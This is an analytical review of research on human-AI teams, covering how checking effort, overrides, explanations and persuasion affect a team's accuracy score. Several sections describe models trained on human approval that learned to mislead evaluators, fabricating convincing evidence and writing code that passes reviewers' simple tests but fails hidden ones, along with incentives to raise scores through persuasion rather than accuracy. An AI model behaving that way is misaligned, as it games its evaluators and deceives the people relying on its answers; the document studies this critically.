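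In *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026), the worker can also do the task by hand, and a better AI can then suddenly lower the team's accuracy. With the default numbers from the paper's example, the worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. The worker gains 8 from a success and loses 6 from a failure, so handing the task to the AI lowers their expected gain from the result by 1.4. If avoiding the effort of doing it by hand is worth 2 to them and they can't spot the AI's mistakes, they hand it over and approve whatever comes back. The employer gains 14 from a success and loses 12 from a failure, so its expected gain from the result falls by 2.6. It recovers only 0.6 of that from the worker's saved effort, which it counts at 30% of its value to the worker.

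If the AI had been right only 55% of the time, handing over would have cost the worker 2.8, so they would have done the task by hand. Improving the AI from 55% to 65% therefore lowers the team's success rate from 75% to 65%. The drop is sudden because, in this model, delegating only some of the time is never the worker's best choice. Once the AI's success rate passes 75%, the team does better than the worker did by hand, but only as well as the AI alone.

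Huang and colleagues also show how to fit the model to real records, using one clinician's diagnoses in 38 cases. The clinician alone matched the experts on 17 cases, and the AI alone on 14. With the AI, the clinician matched them on 15 and took about a third less time. In the fitted model, the clinician caught about 9% of the AI's errors. These figures are a worked example, and a difference of two cases could easily be chance.

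### When people overrate the AI

The models so far assume that the person knows how often the AI is wrong. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, drop that assumption. Their worker has a fixed number of hours and divides them among projects. Each project takes a set-up time t₀, after which the AI attempts it and succeeds with probability A. The worker then reviews the result for a time t, which fixes a failure with probability 1 − e^(−t), where e is now the mathematical constant 2.718. The expected number of successful projects per hour is

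[1 − (1 − A)e^(−t)] / (t + t₀).

More review makes each project more likely to succeed but leaves time for fewer projects. If the worker judges A correctly, review time shrinks as the AI improves and reaches zero when A equals t₀/(1 + t₀), well short of perfection. Output per hour never falls as the AI gets better.

Suppose each project takes one hour to set up. In 100 hours, a worker without AI does best by attempting about 47 projects and completes 32 successfully, a success rate of 68%. Once the AI succeeds on half its attempts, review is no longer worth the time. The worker then attempts 100 projects without review, and 50 succeed. A team score that counts successes per hour rises by more than half, while one that counts the share of projects done right drops from 68% to 50%. Successes per hour may be the right measure for advertising drafts, where a failure does little harm, but it would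 be a poor one for medical scans.

The "scaling paradox" appears when the worker overrates the AI badly enough. Suppose the AI's true success rate is 21% but the worker believes it is 50%. The worker stops reviewing, attempts 100 projects in the 100 hours and completes only 21, compared with 32 working alone. If the same worker had a weaker AI that succeeded 10% of the time, and overrated it in proportion (in the model's terms), they would believe its success rate was 27%, keep reviewing and complete about 32. The better AI therefore cuts output by a third. Underrating the AI does less harm. The worker spends too long on each project, so output grows more slowly as the AI improves, but it doesn't fall.

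Qi and Wang think that experience often fails to correct such beliefs, because an AI's performance varies from task to task and new versions arrive before people have learned the limits of the old ones. People who follow the AI may also never see what would have happened if they had overruled it, and vice versa.

In this model, though, overrating the AI does damage only when the AI is of middling ability. Once the AI is good enough that review isn't worth the time, a worker who overrates it makes the same choice as one who judges it correctly. The contracting paradox, by contrast, gets worse as the AI approaches perfection, and it affects even people who judge the AI correctly.

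### When people keep checking anyway

The result that effort collapses rests on assumptions about people and about errors, and several of them are often false.

Some people check carefully out of pride in their work. If checking itself brings satisfaction worth m per unit of effort, then effort becomes Rp + m. With m = 0.3, R = 1 and an AI that errs on 1% of cases, the person catches 31 errors in 100 instead of one. But the satisfaction has to come from the act of checking. If it comes from finding mistakes or from correct results, the motive weakens as mistakes become rare, just as the incentive from pay does. Gans points out in *But I Like Doing This! Enjoyable Tasks, Contracting, and Automation* that people sometimes give unpaid time to tasks they enjoy, but reading output that is almost always correct doesn't seem likely to be one of those tasks. According to Wharton, professional norms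 alone won't sustain attention when the AI rarely fails.

Liability is a stronger exception. Suppose the person pays a penalty L for each wrong answer and gets no bonus for right ones. Effort is then Lp, so if the AI errs on 1% of cases, keeping effort at 0.5 requires a penalty of 50. The person pays this on only 0.5% of cases, an average of 0.25 per case. If L rises to keep effort at 0.5 as p shrinks, that average doesn't change. The employer can cover it with a modest fixed wage. Yin and colleagues' theorems don't apply here because they assume that pay never falls below zero.

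A surgeon or an auditor who could lose a licence over one bad mistake may already have about the right incentive. Most people who check AI output don't, and no employer can collect an unlimited fine. At an error rate of one in 10,000, the penalty would have to be 5,000. The penalty also works only if someone discovers the mistake and traces it to the person who approved it.

In the model, errors are also spread evenly, so every answer looks equally safe. Suppose instead that the AI errs on 1% of cases overall, but all its errors fall within a recognisable 5% of cases, such as scanned documents with handwriting. Within that group, it errs on one case in five. A person who knows this ignores the other 95% and gives the group the effort that suits an error rate of 0.2. They catch 20 errors in every 100 cases they check instead of one, and keeping them at effort 0.5 on those cases takes a reward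 of 2.5 instead of 50. Bastani and Cachon likewise conclude that firms gain from an AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others. In Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Cachon describes knowing when to let the AI take a task as a separate skill from reviewing or fixing its output.

A developer who is paid for T has little reason to provide this kind of predictability. In the example, the predictability raises the team score from 0.9901 to 0.992. The developer could get the same increase by cutting the error rate from 1% to about 0.8% and leaving the remaining errors scattered.

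Finally, the person may have information that the AI lacks. A caseworker who has met the family may see at once that the AI is using the wrong number of children. If such information lets the person spot half of the AI's errors without deliberate effort, then T is at least 0.995 when A is 0.99. Wharton also reports the economist Alex Moehring's finding that a slightly weaker AI trained on information the person doesn't already have can sometimes work better with that person than the most accurate AI. But a developer can also raise T by collecting the person's information and giving it to the AI. If the family's details go into the database, the AI makes fewer mistakes, and the caseworker is no longer especially likely to notice the ones that remain.

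## Do measured human-AI teams fall back to what the AI achieves alone?

If people check less as an AI improves, the team's score, T, should settle near A, the AI's score alone. But in measured teams where the AI is the stronger member, people usually do better with it than without it, though worse than the AI does alone, often because they overrule too many of its right answers. A developer can then raise T without improving the AI, by getting people to overrule it less.

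### The pooled results

The broadest evidence comes from *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a meta-analysis, or study that pools the results of many others. Its October 2026 run covers 1,955 comparisons of how well people did a task with and without generative AI, drawn from 420 peer-reviewed papers.

The tasks use different scales, so the researchers convert every result to Hedges' *g*, which expresses a difference in standard deviations. For a team compared with people working alone, it is

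g = J × (mean T − mean H) / s,

where s is the standard deviation of the scores and J is a number slightly below 1 that corrects an upward bias in small samples. On a test whose scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a *g* of 0.5 is worth about 5 points.

On average, teams did better than people working alone. This uplift had a *g* of 0.53, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.45 to 0.61. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI does better than about 70% of people without it. But synergy was negative, because teams did worse on average than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI, with a *g* of −0.35 (from −0.52 to −0.18).

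Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, from 54 experiments, could be used for the second figure, because the rest had no measurement of the AI working alone. Most research on human-AI teams therefore can't show whether the person added anything to what the AI would have done.

An earlier review by the same three researchers, published in 2024, covered 106 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI. Teams did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the better of the person and the AI (*g* = −0.23). The two reviews share almost no studies, so the pattern has held despite a large change in the technology. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, single out one result from the 2024 review as decisive. When the person was better than the AI, the team beat both by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the team fell short of it by 0.54.

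Results vary widely around these averages. In the 2026 review, about 93% of the variation in each comparison reflects real differences between experiments rather than chance, as estimated by the I² statistic. Some teams do achieve synergy, including the coders in *CentaurEval*, who worked on tasks that AI models had mostly failed. The size of the average shortfall is also uncertain, since dropping eight outlying experiments shrinks it from −0.35 to −0.20. The method probably exaggerates the shortfall a little too, because it compares each team with whichever of H and A scored higher in its experiment, and the higher of two noisy averages is often inflated by chance.

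Vaccaro and colleagues also looked for features that went with better results. People gained more from the AI when it was stronger than they were, which would happen even if they only copied some of its answers. Teams in which the person and the AI handled different parts of the work did better on both uplift and synergy. The researchers tested many features one at a time without correcting for the number of tests, and they treat these findings as ideas for future experiments.

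AI agents did nearly all the work on the review. OpenAI models screened 15,495 records, read the papers that looked relevant and extracted the numbers. An Anthropic model then rechecked 30 papers at each stage. It agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions on full papers, and it found no wrong mean, standard deviation or sample size. The researchers also checked 30 papers per stage. Checks this small can easily miss errors. If the agents had misread one paper in fifty, a check of 30 papers would miss the problem more than half the time. Because peer review is slow, many of the experiments probably used models well behind those of late 2026.

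### Good overrides and bad ones

To see why a team ends up below the AI, it helps to count what happens when the two members disagree. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, did this for seven sets of medical diagnoses. In each, clinicians gave their own answer, then saw the AI's, and then made a final decision. If clinicians never change an answer that the AI agrees with, then

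T = A + G − B,

where G is the share of all cases in which the clinician rightly overrules the AI, and B is the share in which they wrongly do so. The team beats the AI only if G is larger than B. Under the same condition, it beats the clinician only if switching to the AI's answer is right more often than wrong.

The last column of this table, calculated from the counts that Campagner and colleagues report, gives the share of overrides that were right.

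| Task | H | A | T | Overrides that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 46% |
| Heart traces | 59% | 70% | 66% | 41% |
| Bleeding risk in the gut | 73% | 83% | 78% | 39% |
| Small-bowel inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 49% |
| Spinal fractures | 79% | 78% | 88% | 83% |
| Severity of colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 59% |
| Growths in the colon | 77% | 73% | 80% | 79% |

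In the first four tasks, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, and each team scored between the two. In the last three, the clinicians were slightly more accurate than the AI, and each team beat both.

In the first four tasks, clinicians kept a correct first answer 86% of the time when the AI was wrong, but switched from a wrong first answer only 34% of the time when the AI was right. Campagner and colleagues describe these tasks as a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it, but their own counts suggest nearly the opposite, that the clinicians trusted themselves too much. Having to commit to an answer first may have made the clinicians reluctant to change it. All four tasks used a simulated AI, and people may respond differently to a system they know from their own work.

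For raising T, however, the cause of the bad overrides matters less than the fact that they outnumber the good ones. In the bleeding task, clinicians overruled the AI rightly 410 times and wrongly 649 times. Removing the option to overrule the AI would have raised T from 78% to 83% without any change to the AI itself. A less drastic change, such as requiring a written reason for every disagreement, might achieve much of that gain.

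Removing overrides doesn't always raise T. On growths in the colon, it would have cut T from 80% to 73%. A developer who tests both versions would restrict overrides only where the AI is stronger, but that will be true of more tasks as AI improves. The effort model understates the temptation to restrict overrides because it leaves out cases where a checker changes a right answer to a wrong one. In that model, a developer merely has little reason to encourage checking. In the bleeding task, however, the team would have scored higher if the clinicians had not checked at all.

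### Recruiters and physicians

Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, tested whether people make less effort when the AI is better. He hired 181 professional recruiters to each judge 44 job applications and choose whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. He built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's skills, so he knew the right answers. One group worked alone. The other recruiters had an AI that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or almost always, and he told them how accurate it was. The recruiters practised on the first 12 applications, with feedback after each, and could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

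People usually quote the result that recruiters with the worse AI did better than those with the better one. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, calculated the accuracies from the published regressions. Recruiters alone were right 72.3% of the time, those with the 75% AI 75.4%, and those with the 85% AI 74.4%. The one-point gap between the two AI groups could easily be chance. The difference is clearer, though still borderline (p of 0.05 to 0.06), on a ten-point scale that also credits confidence in correct answers.

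Collins doubts that the accuracy result would replicate, but the evidence on effort is stronger. Recruiters spent about 20 seconds on an application when working alone, 19 with the 85% AI and 30 with the 75% AI. This fits the prediction that people check a better AI less, although recruiters with the 85% AI worked about as long as those with no AI. The descriptions of the two systems also differed in wording, since one was said to make "a few mistakes" and the other "some mistakes", so it is unclear what the recruiters were reacting to.

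Both groups of recruiters scored below A, the score their AI would have achieved alone. The group with the 85% AI fell more than ten points short of it. The group with the almost perfect AI got only about 85% right, because they rejected its advice on roughly one application in seven. In that group, recruiters with a lot of hiring experience gained less than those with little.

Physicians have shown the same reluctance to use a stronger AI's answers. In a 2024 randomised trial by Goh and colleagues, summarised by Margondai and colleagues, physicians with access to GPT-4 had a median diagnostic reasoning score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 92%. This was a single trial of a model that is now old, but later pooled results show the same pattern. Here T stayed close to H, so the team made very little use of the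 AI's ability. The team might have scored far higher if the physician had only been shown the model's diagnosis and asked to sign it, and the physician would have had much less to do.

### A partner that ignored the person

People can also lose their part in the work when they have nothing to approve. In *Human-AI Collaboration* (Mayer, Song and colleagues, 2025), 287 people played a game in which a person and an AI move around a circle and catch moving targets worth up to 15 points each. A target disappears once either player catches it, and they try to get the highest combined score. The players only have to choose targets, since the game steers them to whatever they click on.

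The researchers built five AI partners from the same planning program, which looks up to three targets ahead:

- Ignorant goes after the most valuable sequence of targets and has no information about which one the person is chasing.
- Omit leaves out any target that the person is about to catch.
- Divide does the same and also stays in the half of the circle away from the person.
- Delay follows Omit's rule but pauses between targets for about as long as the person does.
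- Bottom-Feeder follows Omit's rule but goes for the least valuable targets it can find.

Each participant played three-minute rounds with two of the five partners, first with a few targets on screen and then with many, or the reverse. After each pair of rounds, they said which partner they preferred.

With at most five targets on screen, Ignorant produced the best team score, closely followed by Omit. Ignorant scored the most points of any partner, and the people playing with it scored the fewest. It also took the most targets that the person was already chasing. Participants chose it in only 20% of its pairings, compared with 67% for Bottom-Feeder and 65% for Omit. With up to 15 targets on screen, Omit's teams scored slightly higher than Ignorant's, though the difference could be due to chance, and participants still chose Ignorant only 23% of the time.

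Participants favoured partners whose scores were close to their own, and when targets were scarce they disliked partners that took targets from them. One participant said a partner had felt "less like competition and more like a fellow teammate". Neither the participant's own score nor the AI's had a clear effect on which partner they preferred.

In the version with few targets, a developer who chose among these partners by T alone would pick Ignorant. The team score adds the two players' points together, so it doesn't fall when the AI takes a point from the person. Choosing Omit would have lowered the team score only slightly and left people with more to do, but T doesn't measure how much people have to do. The game is simple and the rounds were short. Nobody played alone in the scored rounds, so the study shows that people with Ignorant did worse than people with the other partners, but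 not whether they did worse than they would have without a partner.

### How long did chess players keep adding something?

Chess is the best-known case of people improving on a machine that already played better than they did. In the freestyle tournaments of 2005 to 2008, the person in a centaur team had the final say, and centaurs consistently took first place, according to Shoresh. So synergy is possible even when A is well above H, at least when skilled people have learned their program's weaknesses. But the tournaments were not controlled experiments, and the winners may have had better computers as well as better judgement.

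The programs of 2008 were much weaker than today's, so these results can't show when the person stopped helping. Shoresh's simulations suggest how the advantage might disappear. They pair a program that imitates a strong amateur with an engine that learned by playing against itself. When the two choose different moves, a third program, the manager, picks one. The team's score is its average over 1,000 games, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half.

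When the two players were about equally strong, they scored 0.40 and 0.35 alone. With a strong chess program as manager, the team scored between 0.48 and 0.50. With a manager trained on game results, it scored 0.54, although that manager received only the position and not the two suggested moves. It had learned which player to rely on in each kind of position.

Shoresh then replaced the engine with stronger and stronger versions while keeping the imitation human the same. Both managers still beat the engine alone after the first upgrade, but neither did after the next two. An "oracle" that could simulate how a game would continue after each suggested move still found considerable gains in even the most unequal team, though it used the imitation human's moves sparingly. The imitation human still had a few good moves, but the ordinary managers couldn't identify them.

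The clinicians had the same problem. As the AI gets stronger, good overrides become rarer, so the person has to be more selective for the good ones to outweigh the bad. A real player might do better than the simulation by studying the engine and learning where it goes wrong. But a team that can't tell when the engine is wrong scores highest by never overruling it.

### Is it a failure to match the AI?

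Collins concludes from the recruiters' results that the firm should remove them. With nobody to overrule the AI, the firm would make the right decision 85% of the time instead of 74%. If the AI is best alone and only output matters, a team that matches it hasn't failed. In that case, an interface that stops people from making the AI's answers worse is an improvement, and it would be odd to accuse the developer of gaming the score.

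This objection is right for a buyer who wants only good output, but that buyer has little use for a team score. They could run the AI alone, and A is cheaper to measure than T because it requires no people. Keeping a person just to approve the answers costs money. The recruiters charged about $40 an hour on average, so those with the 85% AI cost roughly 21 cents per application and lowered accuracy by ten points.

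Even where output is all that matters, some mistakes do more harm than others. In the bleeding task, letting the AI decide everything would have fixed 702 wrong answers and introduced 414 new ones, which is a clear gain if every mistake is equally harmful. But if the mistakes clinicians prevented were, on average, more than 1.7 times as harmful as the ones they caused, the hospital would do better to let them keep overruling the AI. T can't show whether this is the case, because it counts every mistake equally.

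The objection is weaker if the hospital wants clinicians to catch the AI's errors. In the same task, clinicians reached the right answer in 49% of the cases that the AI got wrong. If they never overrode the AI, that figure would be zero, while T would rise by more than five points. The higher score might look like better teamwork, but the hospital would have lost a safeguard. It would notice the loss mainly if the AI got worse, for example after a change of equipment, because T would then fall as far as A did.

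Letting people overrule the AI doesn't guarantee they will catch its errors. Margondai and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45%. A hospital that wants a safeguard therefore has to measure how many of the AI's errors its clinicians catch.

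Matching the AI's performance does not show that a team has achieved the other two aims, skill and human control. The law firm's trainees may have practised hard or merely approved the AI's work. A benefits office that stopped its caseworkers from overruling the AI might make fewer mistakes, but the caseworkers would no longer make the decisions.

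## Can a system raise the score by persuading people to accept its answers?

A system can raise the team score, T, by persuading people to accept its answers, provided it is more accurate than they are. In four of the seven diagnostic tasks above, clinicians scored below their AI because they overruled it wrongly more often than rightly, and a more convincing AI might have persuaded them not to. But a convincing AI can also persuade people to accept its wrong answers, so T may rise while people catch fewer errors.

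### The arithmetic of acceptance

Suppose a person sees each of the AI's answers and either accepts it or sets it aside and works out their own. Let a₁ be the share of the AI's right answers that they accept, and a₀ the share of its wrong answers that they accept. Let h₁ be their own accuracy after setting aside a right answer (they may arrive at the same answer themselves), and h₀ their accuracy after setting aside a wrong one. Then

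T = A[a₁ + (1 − a₁)h₁] + (1 − A)(1 − a₀)h₀.

The first part covers the cases the AI gets right, which the team gets wrong only if the person rejects the AI's answer and then makes a mistake. The second part covers the AI's errors, which the team corrects only if the person rejects the AI's answer and then finds the right one.

If an AI is right 90% of the time, with h₁ = 0.6 and h₀ = 0.5, and a person accepts 60% of its answers whether they are right or wrong, T is 0.776. If the AI becomes so convincing that the person accepts every answer, T rises to 0.90, even though the person no longer catches any of its errors.

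When both acceptance rates go up by the same amount, T rises if

A(1 − h₁) > (1 − A)h₀.

The left side is the gain from the AI's right answers that the person no longer replaces with wrong ones, and the right side is the loss from the AI's errors that the person no longer corrects. Here the gain is 0.36 and the loss is 0.05. With the same h₁ and h₀, the loss exceeds the gain when A is below about 0.56. A person who set aside every AI answer would score A·h₁ + (1 − A)h₀. If seeing the AI's answers doesn't affect the person's own work, this equals H, the person's score alone. The inequality then reduces to A > H, so this kind of persuasion raises the team's score whenever the AI is more accurate than the person working alone.

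An AI that really helps would raise a₁ and lower a₀, for example by showing the evidence for its good answers and admitting doubt about the others. The table compares the two kinds of improvement over 1,000 cases, 100 of which the AI gets wrong.

| | a₁ | a₀ | Right answers spoiled | Errors corrected | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 60% | 60% | 144 | 20 | 0.776 |
| Persuasive AI | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0.900 |
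| Helpful AI | 90% | 28% | 36 | 36 | 0.900 |

The last two teams have the same T, A and H, and both have zero synergy, so publishing the baselines wouldn't distinguish them. They differ in overreliance, which means accepting a wrong answer from the AI when the person could have done better. This happens in 50 cases with the persuasive AI and 14 with the helpful one. To detect this difference, an evaluator needs to know which of the AI's answers were right and which the person accepted.

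T does give some credit for real help. If people accepted every right answer and rejected every wrong one, T would be 0.95, whereas a team that accepts everything can't score above A. But the incentive is lopsided. With the numbers above, the formula becomes

T = 0.59 + 0.36a₁ − 0.05a₀,

so a one-point rise in a₁ is worth 7.2 times as much as a one-point fall in a₀. A developer comparing two versions of a product by T would keep a change that made people accept one more right answer in every hundred, even if it also made them accept seven more wrong answers in every hundred. When A is 0.99, the ratio is 79.

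Outside a test, even T is hard to observe. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) point out in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* that comparing a team's accuracy with its members' requires the correct answers, which nobody has at the moment of decision. A company's logs would usually show only the overall share of answers that users accept. That share is 84% for the helpful AI in the example and 100% for the persuasive one, so a developer who used acceptance as a substitute for T would choose the persuasive AI.

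### Explanations that win agreement

Developers often add explanations in the hope that people will notice when the reasoning is bad. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested this with 1,626 online workers, before today's chatbots. The workers judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. Some worked alone, some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted the words or sentences that supported the answer. For the logic questions, it was a short written argument.

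The researchers picked questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so that each could correct the other. On beer reviews, the AI was right 84% of the time and people alone 82%. Workers who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time, more often than either alone. Those who also saw an explanation of the answer were right 88% of the time, a difference that could easily be chance.

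The flat average combined two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explanations raised the workers' accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, so they raised both a₁ and a₀. But on the book reviews, explaining the answer improved accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong, possibly because its mistakes were easy to spot.

The acceptance formula suggests why the team score barely moved. If both rates rise equally, T changes in proportion to A − H, which was only two points on the beer reviews. The same explanations from an AI far more accurate than its users would probably have raised T considerably, and researchers could easily have concluded that the explanations helped people judge the answers. Bansal and colleagues found that nearly all earlier studies that credited explanations with improving team results had used an AI that was more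 accurate than the team.

The amount of text matters too. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to use a language model's explanation to estimate the chance that its answer was correct. In one experiment, they varied the length of the explanations. GPT-3.5's long explanations, for instance, had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, while the briefest replies gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am sure".

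People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured this ability with a statistic called AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the shortest replies, a difference too small to mean much.

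The models' internal probabilities, which users don't normally see, separated right from wrong answers with an AUC of about 0.75 to 0.78. People reading the default explanations reached only about 0.6, so the explanations left out useful information that the models had. The models in both of these studies are now old, and newer ones may give better explanations. But the incentive doesn't depend on the model's age. If extra text makes people accept more answers, both right and wrong, and A is above H, then a developer who tests several explanation lengths against T will find that the longer ones score better.

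### Training on approval

Explanations can have this effect even if nobody designed them to persuade. Training could strengthen it by rewarding whatever people approve of. The standard method for training chatbots, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), adjusts a model toward outputs that people rate highly. The ratings used in this step usually come from a second model, the reward model, which has learned to predict how people would rate an output.

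In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) affected people's judgement. In one task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote short programs. The researchers trained the question-answering model twice, once with a reward model built from Arena votes and once with one built from people's judgements of similar arguments. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two easiest tests, because student programmers in a pilot had mostly checked code with a few simple tests.

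35 experienced readers and 10 programming students judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which was which. Readers had three minutes and could see the passage, and programmers had ten minutes and could run the code. The false positive rate in the table, which corresponds to a₀, is the share of wrong outputs that people approved.

| Training reward | Change in approval (points) | False positives before | False positives after |
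|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Arena votes | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, judgements of arguments | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. Contrary to what the effort model would predict, the evaluators hadn't become lazy. Readers used their full three minutes both times, and student programmers spent slightly longer on code from the trained model, but their checks had become less effective. The trained question-answering model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less when defending a wrong answer. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that passed the programmers' own tests. One such program passed all of those tests but only 27% of the hidden tests. The untrained model's attempt was more readable and passed 58% of the hidden tests, but it usually failed the first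 test a programmer tried.

However, training on approval is different from training on T. Because the questions had only two options, rejecting one meant choosing the other, so the readers' accuracy can serve as a team score. It fell from 57% to 42% when the reward was based on judgements of arguments, and from 59% to 52% when it was based on Arena votes. A developer who measured T against an answer key would have seen the harm and discarded these models. With two options, raising the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers equally increases T only if the AI is right more than half the time, and this one was close to guessing. The danger for a team score therefore comes from a stronger AI, which Wen and colleagues did not test. If the person who used the AI also grades the result, there is no answer key to reveal the harm, and winning approval can raise the score however bad the answers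 are.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) seriously challenge the experiment. They examined the original code and found that training had cut the passages so short that about 87% of the questions were unanswerable from what remained. The reward models weren't given the passages at all. This meant the model couldn't learn to answer correctly and the reward couldn't measure whether its answers were correct, so the model could only learn to sound right.

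Chandna and colleagues repeated the Arena-vote version with a newer model, Llama 3.1, and gave both the model and the reward model the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they limited the information again but kept the newer model, it learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. They report that the original researchers said the limited information was deliberate, because real evaluators often can't check everything either.

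The code review found flaws in all three training set-ups, since training had also cut short about a third of the programming problems. But Chandna and colleagues re-ran only the Arena-vote version, and they didn't repeat the tests with people. They also accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has happened in products trained on users' ratings. The original result is still good evidence that people can become worse judges of a model's output when its training rewards plausibility alone, but it is weak evidence that ordinary training has this effect when it can reward correct answers.

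The two experiments suggest that a system trained on T is most likely to start raising it mainly through persuasion where accuracy has stopped improving. Suppose A is stuck at 0.9 on one type of legal question and users accept only 60% of the answers. More training can't easily make the answers more accurate, but it can still raise T by 12 points by making them harder to doubt.

### How persuasive are current systems?

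The strongest recent evidence concerns opinions rather than questions with known correct answers. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. The models included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

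The AI moved opinions further than every group of people it competed with:

| Human persuaders | AI's advantage (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 8.2 |
| Best performers from a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 4.1 |

The debaters had chosen the topics, done about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to a charity. The AI increased the average gift by 21 pence compared with an unrelated chat, while canvassers from a firm that had raised money for that charity for years increased it by just under 7 pence.

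Most of the AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It replied almost instantly with about 294 words, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to about the same length and speed, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. The unrestricted AI made around 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted one made 12. Across the groups, the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in how far opinions moved, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%.

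People were also bad at telling when an AI or a human was making false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. If the same holds when an assistant defends a wrong diagnosis or a faulty contract clause, a longer defence will raise a₀ about as easily as a₁.

A policy opinion has no correct answer to check, though, whereas someone reviewing a contract can check the AI's answer against the text. The researchers also told the AI to persuade, so the results show that these systems can persuade when instructed to, but not whether training on a team score would produce the same behaviour. At least one developer's training might encourage persuasion directly, since UserRL included an environment that rewarded the model for changing a simulated user's mind.

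After five to ten months, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people who answered again. This decline does little to protect a team, because the person only has to stay convinced until they press "accept", though it would be reassuring if the concern were propaganda.

A test organiser could limit how much the AI may write, as the researchers did. However, people rated the restricted AI nearly 12 points out of 100 lower both on the strength of its arguments and on how much they felt they had learned from it. The limit may have removed some useful information.

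### When persuasion helps people find the truth

Persuasion can also improve accuracy if someone argues the other side. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024), people and language models judged answers to questions about stories they couldn't read. In a debate, two copies of a model that had read the story argued for opposing answers. In a "consultancy", a single model argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time, and the judge could question the model. In both formats, the models could quote the story, and software marked which quotes were genuine.

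Human judges chose the right answer 60% of the time with no help, 78% with a consultant and 88% with a debate. The consultant argued alone, and for the wrong answer half the time, but still improved accuracy, perhaps partly because of the verified quotes. The researchers also made the models more persuasive by generating several arguments at each step and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing. With language models as judges, the only kind used for this comparison, the added persuasiveness raised accuracy in debates, because the side with the right answer gained more than its opponent, but lowered accuracy with consultants.

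An ordinary assistant resembles the consultant because it gives one answer and argues for it. But an assistant in a real product is right far more than half the time, so persuasiveness can affect T differently. Suppose a more persuasive consultant raises a₁ by 5 points and a₀ by 15 on questions with two options. If it is right half the time, as in the experiment, T falls by 5 points. If it is right 90% of the time, T rises by 3 points. The change that made judges less accurate in the laboratory could therefore look like an improvement in a product test.

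Debate would be a better choice for a developer who wants T to rise above A, because it gives people reasons to reject wrong answers specifically. But it takes more of the user's time and may depend on conditions that are hard to reproduce. Khan and colleagues limited each transcript to 900 words, so neither side could win by flooding the judge with claims, which is how the AI seems to have beaten the human debaters. Judges could also rely on verified quotes, but many real questions have no single text to quote from.

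### Saying how sure it is

A simpler remedy is for the AI to state its doubts. Steyvers and colleagues had models introduce their answers with phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I am somewhat sure", and people's confidence in the answers followed the wording. When the researchers kept only the replies whose wording matched the model's internal confidence, people's estimates were closer to the model's true accuracy, and people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

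Their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate, though. Most people lacked the knowledge to do better than the model, so recognising a doubtful answer didn't help them find the right one. In the formula, lowering a₀ adds to T only in proportion to h₀, the person's accuracy after rejecting a wrong answer. Someone who doubts an answer but can't solve the problem could still ask a colleague or look it up, but a test that allows neither gives no credit for knowing when to do so.

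Bansal and colleagues tried something similar by having the AI also argue for its second choice when its confidence was low. This made people less likely to follow the AI when it was unsure, but it didn't significantly improve the team's accuracy either.

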